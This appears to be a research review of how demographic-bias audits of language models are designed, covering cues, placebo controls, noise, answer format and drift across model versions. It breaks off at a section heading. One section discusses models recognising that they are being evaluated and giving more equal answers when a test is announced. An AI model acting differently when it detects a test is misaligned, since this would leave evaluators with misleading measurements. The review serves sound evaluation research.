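The model's classification of a user's race predicted its answers better than the race the researchers signalled. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more to users it classified as Black than to users it classified as White, while a Black cue by itself was associated with only $238 more. The $1,239 difference was not statistically significant in a further check that controlled for length, sentence structure, politeness and other features of the text. Readability predicted the answers in all nine cases.

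OLMo never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, but dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other models. When the question was in AAVE, OLMo advised seeing a doctor about 8% more often, answered "Yes" to legal questions about 4% more often, and recommended salaries about 8% lower. The wording appears to have changed the advice without any inference about race.

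The evidence for that last step is incomplete, since OLMo also failed to classify about a third of the users whose race the prompt stated. A model that reports race so poorly might still represent it internally, and Yang found that models' internal states distinguished AAVE from standard English almost perfectly. Even so, the evidence does not establish that OLMo's view of Black people caused the lower salary recommendations.

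### High correlations and opposite gaps

Weeber and colleagues compared six cues in seven models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and GPT-4o mini. Four of the cues gave the user's name or stated the user's group, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were real conversation histories from PRISM and histories written by a language model. Each cue signalled one of three genders, four ethnic groups or three age bands.

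The 1,666 questions covered much more than the advice questions of Kearney and colleagues. Some asked whether a medical claim was true, and others asked for help writing about a political issue. A third set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. Answers to these counted as accurate if they agreed with the forum's verdict.

The correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 that Weeber and colleagues found between cues only appear to contradict the results of Tonneau and colleagues. Weeber and colleagues did not subtract the answers given without a cue before computing the correlations, and most of the variation in answers comes from the questions. A surgeon's recommended salary will be higher than a cashier's under any cue, and this alone makes the correlation high.

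An invented example with four jobs shows how little such a correlation reveals about groups:

| Job | Statement, group A | Statement, group B | History, group A | History, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | $30,000 | $31,000 | $32,000 | $31,000 |
| Teacher | $50,000 | $51,000 | $52,000 | $51,000 |
| Nurse | $70,000 | $71,000 | $72,000 | $71,000 |
| Engineer | $110,000 | $111,000 | $112,000 | $111,000 |

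Group A gets $1,000 less than group B for every job when users state their group, but $1,000 more when histories signal it. Yet the eight answers under one cue correlate with the eight under the other at more than 0.99, or at 0.90 by the rank correlation that Weeber and colleagues used. The correlation is high because the jobs differ by tens of thousands of dollars and the groups by only $1,000.

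The researchers therefore also tested directly for differences between groups, using 24 combinations of eight question sets and three demographic traits for each cue. A statement in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 combinations, real histories in 9, and a name in the system prompt in only 1. Another cue produced exactly the same differences as real histories in only two of those nine combinations. In 12 of the 15 combinations where real histories produced no significant differences, at least one other cue did.

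Some of their results show how a statement and a history can disagree. In each row, the figure is the first group's result minus the second's:

| Outcome | Groups compared | Statement by the user | Real histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit disputes | White − Black | +4.0 points | −1.2 points |
| Advice to seek medical care | White − Black | −8.9 points | −1.3 points |
| Advice to seek medical care | Aged 18–34 − aged 55 or over | −13.1 points | −0.3 points |
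| Recommended salary | Aged 35–54 − aged 55 or over | −$2,155 | +$666 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the 0.3-point one. The gap reverses in the first and last rows. In the second row, it keeps its direction but is about seven times larger after a statement. In the third row, it almost disappears with real histories.

The figure of two in nine somewhat overstates the disagreement between cues because it requires an exact match. Four ethnic groups form six pairs, so two cues could agree about the largest gap and still not match because a smaller gap was significant under only one of them.

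A bigger weakness is that each group had only five real conversations, and the researchers did not match them by topic. The significance tests treated every answer as a separate observation, although thousands of answers followed the same few conversations. One unusual conversation that raised recommended salaries by $3,330 would raise its group's average by $666. Neplenbroek and colleagues found much larger differences between individual conversations. Some of the nine results for real histories may therefore reflect what a few people happened to discuss.

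Weeber and colleagues conclude that tests that use very explicit cues may overestimate how much models adjust their answers to a user's group. They suggest that a model treats a stated identity as a request to use it, which would be a form of the mistaken tailoring that may explain some losses with bios. They also suggest that text in the user's message has more influence than the system prompt because it comes later, but they note that earlier work found more bias when the information was in the system prompt.

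*Dialect vs Demographics* also gives a reason to doubt that the penalty for a stated identity carries over to dialect. In one of its two models, a stated Black identity led to more refusals than a stated White one, and the gap nearly disappeared when only AAVE signalled the group. These results don't settle the question, because the other model never refused, almost all the "refusals" in the first were evasions such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, and the wording of the requests differed in more than identity.

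### Why indirect cues sometimes reveal more bias

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite. It found more than six times as much bias with indirect cues as with labels in eight open-weight models. The test builds on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes. A typical BBQ question describes an old man and a younger man talking in a park and asks which of them has trouble remembering things. The correct answer is "unknown", because the description doesn't include that information. The indirect version calls the men Person A and Person B, and mentions that A has wrinkles and B has smooth skin.

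The bias score for these questions combines how often a model guesses with how often its guesses follow the stereotype:

bias score = share of questions with a guess × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

A model scores 0 if it always answers "unknown" or if half of its guesses fit the stereotype, and 1 if it always guesses in line with the stereotype.

The open-weight models averaged 0.05 with labels and 0.31 with indirect cues. They guessed on about 13% of the questions with labels and 73% with indirect cues. Under the formula, these averages imply that roughly 69% of the guesses fitted the stereotype with labels and 71% with indirect cues. The indirect cues mostly made the models guess more often, and had little effect on how often their guesses fitted the stereotype.

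The format of the indirect questions did not cause these results. When Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with neutral statements, such as that Person A has a blue pen, the open-weight models answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time.

The answers that each test allowed help explain why the two sets of results conflict. On BBQ, models score well by declining to judge people they know almost nothing about, and they seem to have learned to do so when they see a group label. In the advice experiments, most questions required "Yes", "No" or a number, so models couldn't safely decline, and a label could affect the answer only by changing the advice. The choice of models can't fully explain the conflict, because Llama 3.1 8B was tested in all three studies. Its bias score on *ImplicitBBQ* rose from 0.08 with labels to 0.31 with indirect cues.

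The questions in *ImplicitBBQ* also ask for judgements about third parties rather than advice for the user. Most people would recognise a stereotyped judgement as offensive, but advice tailored to a user's stated age or ethnicity can seem considerate, even when that information is irrelevant. Developers therefore have more reason to train models against stereotyped judgements of third parties than against such advice.

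*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It tested decisions about third parties and counted how often a demographic cue moved the answer towards or away from the person it described. In most models, the balance of these shifts was less favourable to that person when the cue was a name instead of an explicit label. This fits the contrast that Hofmann and colleagues found between explicit mentions of race and dialect. In both cases, models seem to be more careful about people whose group the prompt states explicitly.

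But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Bui and colleagues also tested judgements about third parties and usually found more bias with a dialect label than with the dialect itself.

Indirect cues also differ greatly in strength. Vedula and colleagues asked 110 people which group each of 140 candidate cues suggested and kept the 60 on which they largely agreed. Praying five times a day, for example, identifies someone as Muslim almost as clearly as the label does. The histories that Tonneau and colleagues used gave the models hardly any indication of race. Both are implicit cues, but a strong cue that avoids the sensitive word may produce more bias than a label, while a faint one produces less.

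*ImplicitBBQ* does not cover race, because none of the candidate cues for race had enough agreement. In open-weight models, average bias scores were highest for caste (0.60) and lowest for gender, with social class at 0.43 and religion at 0.11. The three commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, scored between 0.03 and 0.10 with indirect cues. GPT-5 mini guessed on more than half of the questions, but its guesses only slightly favoured the stereotype.

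A proper test of this explanation would vary both the cue and the task, which none of these studies did. For example, an experiment could use the same detail about prayer to describe the user in one version and another person in the next, with and without the option to answer "unknown". If the task is responsible, labels should produce less bias than indirect cues when the model judges someone else, and more when it advises the user.

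### Personas and native languages

Another comparison seems relevant to users whose first language is not English, but its design limits what it can show about them. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) took 600 questions about family, friends, relationships and work from an English-language advice forum and put them to eight models in two ways for each of 12 other languages. For Korean, for example, the model first received the question in Korean, answered in Korean and translated its answer into English. In the second method, it received the English question after the instruction "You are a native Korean speaker".

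The models gave different advice under the two methods. Answers written in the other language offered more help with solving the problem and planning what to do. The researchers also had the models choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and finding a less direct approach. The models chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases with the original English questions and no persona, 32.3% with the persona, and 28.8% when they worked in the other language. The persona therefore reduced confrontation by less than the change of language did.

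Translation errors could have caused some of the difference, since only one method involved translation. But the main results were in the same direction when Won and Hu used only the questions whose meaning was best preserved in translation.

However, this experiment gives the persona to the model. The user is never described as a Korean speaker, so the experiment doesn't measure how models treat Korean speakers. Won and Hu warn that the patterns are not evidence about real language communities. The comparison does show that a one-line description can be a poor substitute for the language it stands for. To apply the idea to users, a researcher could compare an English question from someone described as a native Korean speaker with the same question in Korean, and with an English version written by a real Korean speaker.

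### Using several cues and checking each one

Both teams that directly compared cues recommend using more than one. Weeber and colleagues give the same advice to engineers who test models before release, and add that researchers should vary the wording and the task. They consider real conversation histories the most realistic of their six cues, but don't think any single cue is enough.

Tonneau and colleagues want researchers to choose cues that people really use and to report the result for each cue separately, along with the range of results. A pooled average can hide disagreement between cues. In the invented salary table, the gaps for the two cues average to zero, although neither cue produced equal treatment.

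They also recommend auditing each cue before drawing conclusions about a group. An audit asks three things:

- **How strongly does the cue signal the group?** Researchers can ask the model to guess the user's group, as in the test of race above.
- **What else does it change in the text?** The histories made the average prompt between four and seven times as long, raised its reading level by about five school grades, and made its tone far more positive.
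- **What other social information does it carry?** A name can suggest class as well as race, as the research on hiring audits found.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to build the second check into an experiment. It used 50 scenarios, each with matched conversations on the same topic. In one version, every user message contained an indirect cue to identity. Another version replaced each cue with a neutral detail, and a third stated the identity outright. All versions ended with the same request for five film recommendations. The neutral details work as a placebo swap because they show how much the recommendations change when a user mentions anything personal. This control requires constructed conversations, which may not resemble what people write.

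Wang and colleagues acknowledge that switching between names and labels can change both the size and the direction of measured bias. But their experiment on eating disorders used only bios built from templates, so it can't show whether the gaps it found would persist with a different cue.

Adding cues helps only if they are different in kind. Testing three lists of names adds little to testing one, given the correlation of 0.99, but testing a dialect or a conversation history could overturn the result. Even a well-chosen set of cues gives a range of effects rather than the gap that users experience, because that gap also depends on how often each group shows each cue.

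## How the wording and format of the test change the result

Two persona-swap experiments can use the same cue and still disagree. One may ask for a single word and the other for a ranking, or one may place the cue earlier in the prompt. Such artifacts of the design can produce a difference between groups or hide one. Each of the common ones has a control that detects it:

| Artifact | How it can mislead | Control |
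|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | A model changes its answer even when the prompt stays the same | Run the unchanged prompt several times |
| Added length | Any extra text before the question can lower accuracy | A placebo swap of the same length |
| Template wording | A gap appears under one phrasing and vanishes under another | Several paraphrases, each used for every group |
| Position of the cue | A statement has more effect in one part of the prompt than in another | The identical sentence in both places |
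| Forced one-word answers | A tiny shift reverses the answer, or a larger one leaves it unchanged | The probability of each answer, and some free-form answers |
| Order of options | A model favours whatever comes first | A balanced order, with each option equally often in each place |
| Many comparisons | Some differences look significant by chance | A stricter significance threshold |

### Sampling noise and placebo swaps

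Many audits report a flip rate, which is the share of cases where the answer changes when the stated identity does. That rate means little by itself, because models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running a clinical agent, a model that makes a series of decisions about a patient, ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

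Researchers can reduce this noise by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable word each time. This setting removed all disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but not in a model they reached through a company's servers.

They also worked out how noise and a real effect combine. For a yes-or-no outcome:

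expected flip rate = average disagreement between identical runs of each version + (difference in probability between the versions)²

Suppose a model refuses a question 10% of the time without a bio and 20% of the time with one. Two runs without the bio will disagree 18% of the time and two runs with it 32% of the time, so the noise averages 25%. One run of each version will disagree 26% of the time, which is the flip rate. The bio has doubled the refusals but raised the flip rate only one point above the noise, so a flip rate close to the noise is not evidence of equal treatment.

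The direction of the flips is more informative. In this example, 18 of every 100 pairs change from an answer to a refusal when the researcher adds the bio, and only 8 change the other way. If the bio had no effect, the two numbers would be about equal.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) audits models that assess call-centre staff. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 5.41% of its judgements when the identity changed and 1.33% when nothing did, so noise explains little of the first figure. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 10.88% and 9.00%, so the size of any identity effect is uncertain.

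*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* accounts for noise by giving both versions of a prompt the same random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) and by reporting the smallest effect the audit could have detected. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a null result means equal treatment or too little data.

Changing "male" to "female" in a medical question alters the wording as well as the patient's gender, and a model may react to any change of wording. Running the same prompt again cannot detect this reaction. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested for it with placebo swaps in *Compared to What?*. Changing the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to 919 medical exam questions, while paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

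Yang and colleagues then re-examined the MedPerturb data, in which changes in gender and style had altered models' treatment decisions more often than clinicians'. This time, their paraphrases changed about the same share of the text as the swap did. The swap had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases in only 5 of 120 tests, and chance alone could produce about six such results at the usual 5% threshold. The models' changed recommendations may still be unwarranted, but most of them seem to reflect a general sensitivity to wording.

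Even with the placebo comparison, the same method detected a clear gender bias when the task was to identify people's occupations from short biographies.

A persona swap that adds a bio needs a larger placebo than a paraphrase, because a bio adds several sentences and a paraphrase changes only a few words. One option is a bio of equal length that describes hobbies and daily routines but not schooling or language. Without such a control, it's hard to say why Llama 3 scored 21 points lower on science questions when the bio described a well-educated American.

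The placebo should also match the bio's reading level. In the experiments by Tonneau and colleagues, the type of cue explained 45% of the variation in how difficult the prompts were to read. A single placebo might happen to be harmless, so *Principled Personas* (2025), which studies personas assigned to the model itself, tests several irrelevant details and reports the worst result.

Even a good placebo shows only how much answers ordinarily vary, and a disparity can be smaller than that. Suppose rewording a question shifts salary advice by $500 in random directions, while a bio indicating one group always lowers it by $100. The bio's effect is smaller than the placebo's, but it consistently leaves that group worse off.

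### Conflicting results on the position of the cue

Researchers disagree about whether a stated identity has more effect in the system prompt or in the user's message. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, found more bias with the system prompt, whereas Weeber and colleagues found the most differences between groups when the user stated the identity. The two studies differed in much more than position:

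| | Neumann and colleagues | Weeber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | States the identity and tells the model to answer in keeping with it | States the identity |
| User's message | States the identity | States the identity |
| Tasks | Describing 50 demographic groups, and ranking cases for scarce resources | Advice, medical claims, personal disputes and political writing |
| Measure of bias | How much descriptions and rankings change with the user's identity | Significant differences between groups of users |
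| Models | Six commercial models | Six open-weight models and GPT-4o mini |

The most serious difference is the extra instruction in the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while their user message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The instruction asked the model to tailor its answer, so it could have increased the effect even if it had been in the user message.

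Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies fit this explanation. When the system prompt described the user as a socialist, Claude wrote that centrists maintain a status quo that exploits workers. Claude described centrists neutrally when the same identity appeared in the user's message instead.

Weeber and colleagues used nearly the same wording in both places, such as "The user is" and "I am", with five paraphrases of each. An extra instruction therefore cannot explain their result.

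GPT-4o mini was the only model in both studies, and its results conflict less than the studies' main findings do. Neumann and colleagues measured bias in the descriptions as the gap in negative sentiment between the most and least negative versions written for different users. This gap was practically the same in both positions for GPT-4o mini (a difference of −0.003), but it was 0.335 larger with the system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

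The ranking task also gave mixed results. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, an identity stated in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than one stated by the user. But when the prompt only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hints came from the user. This measure counts any change in the ranking, harmful or not, so it shows sensitivity rather than a disparity.

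Researchers could isolate the effect of position by putting the same sentence in both places, with and without the instruction to tailor, and asking the same questions each time. For now, the two studies don't support a general rule about where a cue has more effect.

### Answer format, wording and chance findings

A forced answer can exaggerate a difference or hide it. If the probability that a model answers "Yes" falls from 51% to 49%, its most likely answer changes to "No". A larger fall, from 95% to 85%, leaves the most likely answer the same.

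Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronoun six models used for a person with a given physical trait, such as long hair. Changing the prompt affected the pronouns the models chose more than the probabilities they assigned to each pronoun. Probabilities are the steadier measure, but users receive only the answer, so a study should report both where it can.

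Forced answers may also make gaps more common. Weeber and colleagues found significant differences between groups in 3 of 18 combinations of cue and trait on their one open-ended task, writing about political issues. They found them in 11 on personal disputes, which required a yes or no. But they also found them in only 3 on political questions with forced answers, so the subject could explain the contrast as well as the format.

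Small changes in wording can reverse a result. Gao and Kreiss edited the prompts of two published tests of gender bias to draw more attention to gender. The measured bias changed significantly and sometimes switched direction. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness evaluation, found that the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, passed or failed depending on which of several plausible test designs the researchers used. Researchers who use only one template can't tell whether they have found a stable property of the model.

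Making many comparisons also increases the risk of false positives. With 36 independent tests, no real effects and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 84%. A common remedy, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, sorts the results by p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect) and applies stricter thresholds. If only one of the 36 p-values is low, it must fall below about 0.0014 to count as significant. The correction can therefore miss small but real effects.

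### Ratings, rankings and disguised comparisons

The most detailed evidence about format comes from audits in which models make decisions about applicants. These audits show how much a test's design can change its result, though they don't measure how well a chatbot helps the person asking.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented requests for help with medical costs, rent or education, using names to signal the claimants' race and gender. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

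The direction of bias changed with the task. In ratings, Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants scored 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than White claimants. In rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions lower than White claimants, or about one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants also ranked lower, but not significantly, and there was no effect for Black claimants. The reversal is small and well supported only for Asian claimants. The models rated requests one at a time but ranked them side by side, so the reversal could have come from the switch to ranking or from seeing the requests together.

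Lukk used two kinds of prompts for the dollar task: transparent prompts, which repeated the same request under different names and so made the comparison obvious, and disguised prompts, in which the requests also differed in their circumstances. The average racial gap was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones. Both are small compared with the $2,500 that each of four claimants would receive in an equal split.

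The gap was smaller in the transparent prompts because most models divided the money equally. The median model did so in every transparent prompt about race but in only 2% of the disguised ones. A test that compares identical requests could therefore miss a disparity that appears when the requests differ.

However, part of the $121 may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group came out ahead, so random differences could not cancel out. Only the unequal splits contain random variation, and they contain a lot of it. None of the seven types of prompt was a placebo, which would have shown how large a gap arises without any difference in race.

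### An attempt to find the reversal elsewhere

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and signalled race and gender only through names. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked four at a time with ties allowed. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction.

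Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their analysis could find a gap by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with too much uncertainty to distinguish either from zero. The analysis therefore works for moderate gaps, but the gaps in dispute are smaller.

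The researchers therefore collected more rankings for hiring, which ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 positions. That limit is below the 0.067 positions that Lukk found for Asian claimants. A penalty of that size remains possible in lending and triage.

They also used placebo bundles, sets of four applications of varying quality whose names all signalled the same race and gender. They divided these names into arbitrary groups and measured the gap between the groups. Any such gap must come from the design or from chance, so the placebo shows how large a racial gap has to be before it suggests an effect of race. The same control would help to interpret Lukk's $121.

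The lack of significant results doesn't prove that the models treated everyone equally. In both hiring and lending, they rated Black applicants about 0.05 points higher than White applicants, and each confidence interval excluded zero before correction. These differences are in the same direction as Lukk's result and about half as large. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave their five models the original aid requests, both of Lukk's effects appeared in the same direction, but neither was significant. The case against a general reversal is therefore fairly strong for hiring and weaker elsewhere.

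The order of the applications mattered at least as much as any name. Being listed first raised an application by 0.11 positions in the ranking. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. The researchers balanced the order, so it could not create a false racial gap, but it could in a test that always listed the White applicant first.

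The same study produced a false reversal. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instruction for a subset of the hiring applications, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than White applicants. But the schedule that assigned names to this subset had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank from −0.32 to −0.01.

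If a persona-swap experiment gives each bio a different sample of questions, the samples may differ in difficulty. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy on each sample without any persona cues. If accuracy already differs, the questions account for part of the gap between groups.

### Whether models recognise the test

Lukk suggests that models split the money equally because they recognise a fairness test and give the socially desirable answer. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. But a model could also split the money equally without recognising a test. It may have learned to give neutral answers to prompts that resemble the bias tests in its training text, or equal treatment may be the right response to identical requests.

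Gao and Kreiss found that models used "they" more and "he" less when prompts included test-like instructions or mentioned gender openly. This fits the explanation from training text. The researchers stress that the models need not be aware of being tested, since a learned association between a type of prompt and a type of answer would be enough to produce the change.

Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request had been for. In open answers, the models said that 89% of requests to rank identical applications under names suggesting different races were tests of fairness or bias. They also ranked the applicants equally every time. But the results were the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties may have had nothing to do with race, because identical applications provide no basis for ranking one applicant above another.

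The format of the recognition question also changed the result. When the question was multiple choice and listed a fairness test as an option, the models chose that option for 70% of the disguised rankings and 74% of the placebo rankings, which contained no demographic difference. In open answers, they described only 2% of the disguised rankings and 5% of the placebo rankings as fairness tests. Listing a fairness test as an option evidently creates much of the apparent recognition.

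Asking a model about a prompt measures how it describes the prompt, which may not affect its behaviour. To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, researchers have to vary that recognition. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, did this by adding a sentence that announced an evaluation. The announcement greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models. The study did not test the effect of users' identities, but it shows that the appearance of a test can suppress a bias.

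### Whether a user's bio looks like a test

No published study appears to have measured how often models conclude from a user's bio that they are being tested, or whether that changes their answers. The audits of applicants are a poor guide, because models recognized those tests by seeing nearly identical applications side by side, and a persona-swap prompt contains only one user. When the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study judged a single application, none of them called it a fairness test in their open-ended answers.

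A bio can also look suspicious because it is out of place before a science question. If it makes the prompt look like a test, the model may treat users more equally than usual, and the experiment will understate the disparity in ordinary use. If it looks like a request to tailor the answer, as Weeber and colleagues suggest, the experiment will overstate the disparity.

For Claude 3 Opus, excessive tailoring or role-play seems a more likely explanation than test recognition, because a model trying to look fair would be unlikely to mock users' English. Newer models could behave differently, and a small gap in one of them might mean that it treats users equally or that it recognised the test.

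Researchers could measure how often models recognize the test by showing a model its own prompt in a separate session and asking an open question about the prompt's purpose. They would need to do the same with placebo bios and with questions that have no bio, to find out how often models label those prompts as tests too.

To measure how the presentation of the bio affects answers, researchers could run each swap in three versions. The first would use the bio alone. The second would add an announcement that the prompt is part of an evaluation. The third would give the bio an ordinary reason to be there, such as a profile the user completed when signing up. If the announcement narrows the gap between groups, the appearance of a test can hide a disparity. If the ordinary reason widens the gap, the bio alone was probably already hiding part of it. If the ordinary reason narrows the gap, the oddness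 of the bio was probably causing the model to tailor its answers too much.

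## Whether findings hold across model versions

In February 2026, MIT News announced the experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues as a finding about "leading AI models". The researchers had posted their results 20 months earlier. They had tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were leading models at the time, and Llama 3 8B, which was small even then. By September 2026, Anthropic was offering Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, both several generations later. The results are evidence about today's chatbots only if such findings carry over from one version to the next.

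### The missing re-run

Nobody appears to have published a re-run of the bio experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, because the paper includes its prompts and the four main bios, and asking a model all 1,817 questions with each bio and with no bio takes 9,085 short replies.

Recent experiments with other designs have had mixed results. Yang found that GPT-5.5 reasons less well in AAVE, and Zhou and colleagues found that less fluent prompts get worse replies from open-weight models. But Goel and colleagues, who tested models including Gemini 3.8 Flash, found almost no difference in refusals between stated identities.

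*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) also found very little difference between identities. It tested housing recommendations from three models, including Claude Opus 5, which received 60 scenarios under four identity conditions, three times each. Only one of the study's 48 comparisons between identities remained significant after correction for multiple testing. When the prompt disclosed a housing voucher, the "rent gap" used to score Claude's recommendations fell by $27.60 a month.

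The researchers did not count this as systematic bias, because repeated runs of the same prompt varied far more than the identity conditions did (a variance of 6,509 compared with 253). They set that rule in advance, which protects against overinterpreting a chance result, but it can lead them to miss a small, consistent effect. A voucher may also be a fair reason to recommend a different home.

Developers publish system cards with major releases, describing a model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model generally does as well as or better than Opus 4.7 in several areas, including "bias & integrity". In the card for Sonnet 5, it reports performance similar to that of its previous models in the same area. These summaries are too broad to show whether a user like Alexei gets better answers than before.

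More than one of Anthropic's cards also includes a section on BBQ, the stereotype test that *ImplicitBBQ* extends. But a model's BBQ score can improve without any change in how the model treats its users.

Comparisons between neighbouring versions can also miss a slow change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mainly compares the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking, much as Anthropic compares Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7. If a gap between groups grew by one point with each of five releases, every comparison could show "similar" results even though the gap had grown by five points in total.

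### Agreement between models and a reversal in hiring

In the experiments by Weeber and colleagues, the choice of model affected the answers more than the choice of cue did. Answers correlated at 0.68 to 0.88 across models and at 0.91 to 0.96 across cues. Models from the same family agreed more closely, especially the two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

Successive versions from one developer might therefore agree fairly well, but the study did not include any. Even if results were highly correlated between versions, the gap between groups could still reverse, as it did between cues.

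In the hiring audit *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found such a reversal. They asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real job postings. Each model received 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. The table gives the gap in callbacks for five of the models, where a positive number means more callbacks for White names.

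| Model | Released | White − Black callbacks | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points | No |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, two did so only before correction for multiple testing, and four showed no significant gap. The gender results were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but the later models favoured women or neither.

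Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained the old bias out of their models, overshot, and then moved towards neutrality. The evidence for this sequence is thin. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2023, so its bias might not have been typical of that year. The evidence for the move towards neutrality comes mainly from GPT-5.4 mini, and another later model, GLM-5.1, still favoured Black names by 1.60 points. Two models from July 2024 also differ by 2.4 points, almost as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini do. Developer and model size may therefore matter about as much as release date.

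The audit and the null results that Vohra and Ravikiran obtained with newer models both concern applicants rather than users. The audit still shows that an effect measured in one model can be absent or reversed in a later one, even when the test stays the same.

### Changes under the same name

A chatbot's behaviour can change under the same name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June than in March. Its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

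Much of GPT-4's fall in accuracy came from a change in how it answered rather than a loss of mathematical ability. When prompted to reason step by step, it wrote an average of 638 characters per answer in March but only about four in June, when it called almost every number composite. Half of the numbers were prime, so calling them all composite would give an accuracy of about 50%. When Chen and colleagues asked for only a yes or no, the two versions were much closer, at 59.6% and 51.0%.

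A persona swap can mislead in the same way. Poole-Dayan and colleagues told models to reply with one of the answer choices and nothing else. If a later version follows that instruction more strictly, it may stop refusing Alexei's questions or imitating his accent, regardless of what it infers about him.

AI products can change within weeks or months. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, seven weeks after the previous version, and reported 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

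*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how long an audit stays accurate. In September 2025, Facchini asked four models how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 prompts again.

GPT-4.1 still offered more to founders from elite universities, but the premium had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966. An advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects in the audit had changed significantly (p = 0.005), although no single change was significant once the analysis allowed for the small number of names. Facchini did not record which model the service returned in 2025, so the comparison has to rely on the model name in the original code.

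Replacing a model can also move a bias to a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its 2026 successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them about €9,000 more. A researcher who looked only at the amounts would conclude that the bias had shrunk.

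Some biases may last longer than others. The elite premium appeared in all 16 of Facchini's runs on a single pitch, which covered models from five developers. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) compared versions of Llama, Mistral, Yi and GPT models and also found that bias related to educational background persisted. Developers have strong reasons to train models against racial and gender bias, but a degree can be legitimate evidence about a job applicant or founder. If this is why educational bias lasts longer, the penalty for low schooling in the bio experiment might outlast a racial one. But that penalty might have a different cause, because a degree is not relevant to whether a user should be told what a bar graph is.

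### Why results change

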